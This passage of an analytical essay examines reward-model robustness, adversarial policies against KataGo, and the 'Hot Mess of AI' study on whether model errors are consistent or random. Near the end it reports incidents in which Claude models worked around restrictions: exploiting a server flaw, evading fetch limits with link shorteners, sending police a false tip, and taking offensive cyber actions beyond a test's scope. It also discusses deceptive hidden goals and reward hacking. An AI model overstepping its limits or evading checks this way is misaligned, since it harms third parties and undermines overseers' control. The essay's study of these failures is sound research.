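The outcome of optimisation depends on the reward model's errors. If they are independent of quality and follow a normal distribution, the winning answer keeps getting better as $N$ grows. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score eventually stops being evidence of quality, and the winner is no better than a random answer. If the errors are largest for bad answers, the winner can be worse than a random one. In one simulated failure of this last kind, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of about 83%.

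On real data, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in writing code. But their largest collection of data had only 32 answers per question, and by their own theory, a pool can't show what happens with more answers than it contains. For two sets of mathematics problems, they had 256 answers per question. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy never fell significantly as $N$ grew. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy on the harder set peaked at the best of 4 and was six percentage points lower at the best of 256. Masking the text of the question while keeping its place in the conversation caused no significant fall, so the unfamiliar format seems to have mattered as well as the missing information.

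A developer would like to know in advance which reward model will train a good language model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's ordinary accuracy and the performance of the trained model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found different results for different uses of a reward model. In its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers.

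The score was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models. Only the worst reward models gave clearly worse results, and those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good language models. The exceptions were reward models built from a different family of language models than the one in training, or trained on different prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often gave no improvement. A fixed test of accuracy did not reveal this harm from distribution shift, and Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

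Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measured robustness to unfamiliar inputs directly. They took pairs of answers where people preferred one, and calculated each reward model's confidence in that preference before and after a change that should not matter. There were ten kinds of change, including typing errors and irrelevant links in the question, and synonyms, new formatting or translation in the answers. If $\Delta$ is the loss of confidence on a pair, the size of the effect is

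$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta)}$$

On ordinary conversation, 21 of the 26 reward models failed the audit. Translation and synonyms hurt performance most. The models were robust on mathematics and code, but not on conversation or on whether to refuse a dangerous request. Judging refusals is the closest of these tasks to what alignment researchers want a reward model to do.

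Zang and colleagues then tested whether the audit predicts training results. They used five reward models with low risk scores and five with high scores to each train the same language model twice, once on clean data and once on data with similar changes. GPT-5 judged which of the two trained models gave better answers. The model trained on altered data tended to do worse when the reward model had a higher risk score, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

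This is the best evidence here that a helper model's robustness score predicts something about the system it trains. The correlation overstates the relationship, though, because the team deliberately picked reward models from both ends of the scale. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one and the order within each group had been random, the correlation would still have averaged about −0.76. GPT-5 also judged the logic, accuracy and depth of the answers. A fragile reward model evidently trains a less competent language model under these conditions, but Zang and colleagues did not check whether the language model had learned a wrong goal.

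*The Policy Cliff* (2025) summarises an experiment that comes closer to testing a model's goals. Wen and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model that had learned from human preferences. People's ratings of the language model's performance rose by 9.4, while an independent measure of its true performance fell by 1.8. The language model had become better at convincing people but not at the task.

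### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Even if more robust helpers would protect a system's goals, developers may not be able to rely on ordinary progress to make them robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. These opponents win by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

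Go seems a favourable place to build a defence, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the program has more skill than it needs, and people easily learn to handle the weak spot. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training on positions from the known attack, which KataGo's developer had already added. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to train against each other. The third was a new program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The team then trained new attackers against each defended program. One of the results below comes from *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work. "Visits" measure how much a program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

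| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that the May 2024 version was weaker than its predecessor. The defences did make attackers win less often, especially when KataGo searched more. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Attacks still took little computing power, though, and that attacker needed less than 5% of what went into the program it beat.

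A fixed benchmark would have missed KataGo's remaining weakness. After training on attack positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up of that attack. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the same attacker a little further, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, and people find them no harder to handle than the original. KataGo had learned to defend against its training examples without learning what they had in common.

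KataGo's blunders are failures of competence, so the Go experiments support the prerequisite reply's premise that high average skill doesn't guarantee competence in the worst case. They are also relevant to reward models, because the attackers could test KataGo's network as often as they liked, just as a language model in training gets a score for every answer it tries. But the results depend on an opponent that searches for weaknesses, so they provide little evidence about natural shifts such as fog or a new hospital. They also provide no evidence that a robust program would be more likely to have the right goal.

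### The experiment that is missing

Researchers have shown that a mentor's help reduces wrong-goal behaviour in small agents, but they have not shown that a detector of unfamiliar inputs triggers that help at the right times. For language models, they have shown that reward models become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs and under optimisation, and that a more fragile reward model can produce a worse language model. The language models in these experiments were also small by late-2026 standards. None of these experiments changes only the robustness of a system or its helper and then counts competence failures and goal failures separately.

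Such an experiment is feasible when researchers choose the wrong goal in advance, as they did in CoinRun. They could train language-model agents on tasks where the intended goal and a decoy always coincide, separate the two in testing, and record whether the agent reached the intended goal, the decoy or neither in each attempt. They would then repeat the training with a more robust reward model, or add a detector. Trinh and colleagues' results show why a detector needs a comparison with random requests for help. A more robust reward model needs a comparison with one that is equally accurate on familiar inputs but more fragile. Otherwise, a general gain in ability could be mistaken for an effect of robustness. The figures below are invented to illustrate possible results.

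| | Intended goal | Decoy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| With method A | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| With method B | 65% | 30% | 5% |

Both methods raise the success rate by 15 points and would score the same on a benchmark that measures only success. Method A halves the pursuit of the wrong goal, as expected under the prerequisite reply. Method B turns most of the harmless failures into successes or into competent pursuit of the decoy, as expected under the backfire claim.

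Something like the second pattern has already appeared in a robot simulator. *CriticHack* (2026) describes training robots against a reward model that scores visual input. Success at the task rose, but one specific kind of misunderstanding also became more common. The researchers could tell because they measured both from the simulator's record rather than from the reward. The cause was optimisation against an imperfect reward, not a robustness method, but the same kind of measurement would distinguish method A from method B.

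## Sorting the errors of recent language models into inconsistent and systematic failures

Without such an experiment, we can still look at how recent language models usually fail. The accident reply holds only if incompetence is common enough to do regular harm. The severity claim is about how bad a wrong-goal failure is when it happens, so it could be true even if such failures were rare. Rarer failures would have to be correspondingly worse to account for as much of the expected loss.

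In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same questions many times and checked whether it failed in the same way each time. They liken consistent failure to the pursuit of a wrong goal and call inconsistent failure a "hot mess". Four of the five authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The method relies on an old statistical identity:

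$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random seed with which it generated text. On the multiple-choice knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They define error-incoherence over a set of questions $q_i$ as the share of the error that comes from variance:

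$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means the model repeats the same errors on every try, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The example below uses invented answer patterns for a question with options A to D, where A is right. Each answer is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and error is measured as squared distance. The main results use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, but squared distance gave qualitatively similar results.

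| Answers in 30 samples | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A 15 times, B, C and D 5 times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If these were four questions put to one model, its error-incoherence would be 1.35/4.2, or about 0.32. The question it always gets wrong accounts for nearly half the total error, which lowers the ratio.

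In the last row, the ratio is 0.9 even though the model's only mistake is choosing B, because it makes that mistake rarely. In general, if a model gives one particular wrong answer in a share $p$ of samples and the right answer otherwise, its error-incoherence is $1-p$. A rare failure therefore counts as mostly incoherent even if it is the same every time.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

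Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about risky attitudes in AI systems, such as a wish to survive. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For software repairs, they recorded which of the project's automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that result with passing every test.

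In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length or the number of actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, the team split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

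The effect of model size was less clear. On MMLU, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that growing models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If that held for language models in general, it would count against the critics' picture of a system that stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. But these networks were trained on correct demonstrations of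 a single objective, and nothing in their training resembled the coin that always lay beside the right-hand wall.

Averaging several answers reduced inconsistency, as theory predicts. With $E$ answers, variance falls in proportion to $1/E$ and bias does not change. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

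### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their summary for a wider audience shows how severe such accidents could be with the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. If their prediction is right, the accident reply becomes stronger, because incompetence would cause disasters as well as everyday errors.

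The forecast comes with a caveat about goals that developers train for by mistake. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The CoinRun agent's error belongs to the first part, since its reward was correct. If a language model learns to score well on a faulty reward model, its error belongs to the second.

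The team believes that its tasks specified the objective without meaningful error. It worries that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ will come to dominate when developers specify the objective badly, because variance and $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ should both shrink as models improve, while a mistake in the objective stays. The team concludes that work on reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) and on misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. That conclusion is close to the best version of the prerequisite reply, which favours robust reward models over robust agents, but it gives no particular support to benchmarks of corrupted photographs.

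### What the critics dispute

Alignment researchers criticised the work at length in online discussions. One complaint is that a ratio doesn't measure how much error there is. A very capable system with almost no bias and slightly more variance would have high error-incoherence but could still overpower people. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by this measure. The ratio also doesn't measure what a model does when it succeeds, so it can't show whether the model can carry out a long plan.

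Other critics think the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. They point out that harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind, so if mistakes tend to be random and wrong goals don't become more common with difficulty, the ratio will rise without revealing anything new. The comparison of long and short reasoning on the same question was meant to control for difficulty, but its result has another possible explanation. A short plausible argument may justify only one or two of the options, whereas a long one can justify any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more scattered answers for any model, because of how the questions work.

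The critics also thought the summary of the results on model size was selective. In another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The most direct objection to the severity claim concerns deception. A system that hides a wrong goal would answer test questions as well as it could and act on the goal only when it expected to succeed. Its measured errors would be ordinary slips, and its error-incoherence might be high. Critics say the study in effect assumes that no such systems exist.

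Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for the hasty public summary but defended the study. He says the team expects models to become better at reaching their targets and is asking what the remaining failures will look like. Companies are working hard to reduce total error, but he thinks they make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. He also prefers to extrapolate from measured trends rather than thought experiments, because trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones.

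Sohl-Dickstein agrees that a capable model could have tiny bias and somewhat larger variance, and considers that a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal nobody trained it for, the goal would vary between copies and over time, which would make it harder for the copies to act together. He says deception counts as bias in the framework, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want.

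That is a fair way to classify a deceptive system, but it doesn't answer the objection about detecting one. Bias shows up only if the test includes situations where the hidden goal changes what the system does. None of the study's benchmarks was designed to separate an intended goal from a decoy, as the CoinRun test did by moving the coin, so a wrong goal may not have shown up in a model's results.

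One commenter gave a better argument for the study's relevance. A skilled planner with a wrong goal would usually have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that models do not combine robust skill with a wrong goal. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak for the reason just given. It also comes from models of summer 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

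### Why the split is not the one the critique needs

Even perfect measurements of bias and variance would not distinguish failures of competence from failures of goal. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time, so its error is pure bias, but it is still a failure of competence. One critic made this point about the small networks that imitated an optimiser, arguing that their bias came from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself produce a tendency to behave in a certain way. Mikulik's readers raised the same difficulty about image classifiers in 2019.

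A wrong-goal failure can also be inconsistent. Suppose an agent ignores its instructions in one run out of five and then skilfully does something its users never wanted. By the formula above, the error-incoherence is 0.8, which looks like a hot mess. So there are four cases, not two:

| | Failure of competence | Failure of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every run | A model always miscounts the objects in one picture | The CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin |
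| Some runs | A model counts correctly in five tries out of six | An agent skilfully oversteps its instructions in one run out of five |

Hägele and colleagues' measure separates inconsistent errors from systematic ones, but the critique is about the difference between capability failures and objective failures. Another member of the team conceded in the online discussion that "coherence" was a confusing name, and suggested that the study measures how consistent errors are across samples.

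The difference between the rows still matters for safety in practice, because developers can find a consistent failure by testing once in the right conditions, while an occasional one takes many repetitions. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 30 runs will miss it about 74% of the time.

### Easy questions, asked many times

Models much newer than those in *The Hot Mess of AI* still make both consistent and inconsistent mistakes, even on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Each model attempted every question six times.

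The top five models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. If the model got $c_j$ of its six tries right on question $j$, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where the division applies to each of the four questions. A single mistake in six tries at one question cuts the score for the family to 5/15, or a third. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

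On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some of its six tries, so erratic answers explain only part of the lower scores. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

The consistent part is especially large for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and it would get all four of four tries wrong 2.1% of the time. Nearly all its errors must therefore come from questions it never gets right. For the other 17 models, the failure rate over four tries is roughly 50 to 70% of the single-try rate, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. GPT-6.2 Astra's result fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that, on easy questions, the remaining errors of larger models were more consistent.

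These consistent errors are examples of ignorance that counts as bias. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 tries altogether, but had little trouble with the other three. The models came from three different companies, so a shared goal of getting that question wrong is an implausible explanation.

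Inconsistent errors were often failures of competence too. Of 132 slips in carrying out simple text procedures, 111 came from the smallest models, and 42 were responses that reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. More reasoning reduced such slips. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The gain on symbolic tasks was much larger than the slight one Hägele and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different models and measures of consistency.

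A small group of errors looks more like goal misgeneralization. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a puzzle in which a key detail had been changed. The textbook answer had presumably always been correct before, like running right in CoinRun. But the model may only have misread the question, which would produce the same answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People working without tools answered the original questions correctly on 90.8% of single attempts, so the leading models are more accurate than people on a single try, though nobody measured how consistent the people were. Even so, 97.8% is below 99% reliability, on tasks far simpler than driving or diagnosis.

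This supports the accident reply's premise that incompetence is common even in the best systems. But miscounting coffee mugs is harmless, and the models in the test could not act on their answers.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Models that can act have made different mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting at data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

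A workaround of this kind is closer to competent pursuit of a wrong objective than to an ordinary failure of competence. An incompetent model would have been stuck at the restriction, but Claude found another way to do what it had been asked. The wrong objective here would be "finish the task" instead of "finish the task within the limits". The case is mild, since the task came from its users and Claude did not bring a hidden aim of its own.

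Claude Haiku 4.5's submission of a sensitive form is harder to classify. On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its assignment was to think up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

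The model did what the instructions literally allowed, so the specification was partly at fault. The model may also have failed to understand that a false tip could waste detectives' time or hurt a grieving family, which would be a kind of incompetence. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

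In a more serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic normally applies against cyberattacks were off.

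If we count each run only as within or beyond the intended scope, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. By that measure the failure is mostly variance, although the model's actions in the nine out-of-scope runs took considerable skill.

A mistaken belief could still be the cause, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. Anthropic tested this explanation on a separate set of cybersecurity incidents that it reported in September. When researchers edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, which is difficult to explain by ignorance alone. Anthropic calls the actions in those incidents misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done,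 and in some cases tried to stop the task. None of this behavior amounts to Mikulik's example of a system that hinders attempts to shut it down.

We can't tell from these sources which kind of failure is more common. Kelly and colleagues counted every failure in 58,752 tries, whereas Anthropic's October report describes cases the company happened to find, without giving the total number of runs. The tasks could also reveal different failures, since a test on the open internet gives a model a restriction to work around, unlike a question about coffee mugs.

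The Mythos 5 runs also show why greater reliability would not necessarily make agents safer. Training that makes a model more consistent should reduce its failures on *Humanity's First Exam*. The same training could move the count of nine runs out of 43 towards either zero or 43, depending on which behaviour it reinforces.
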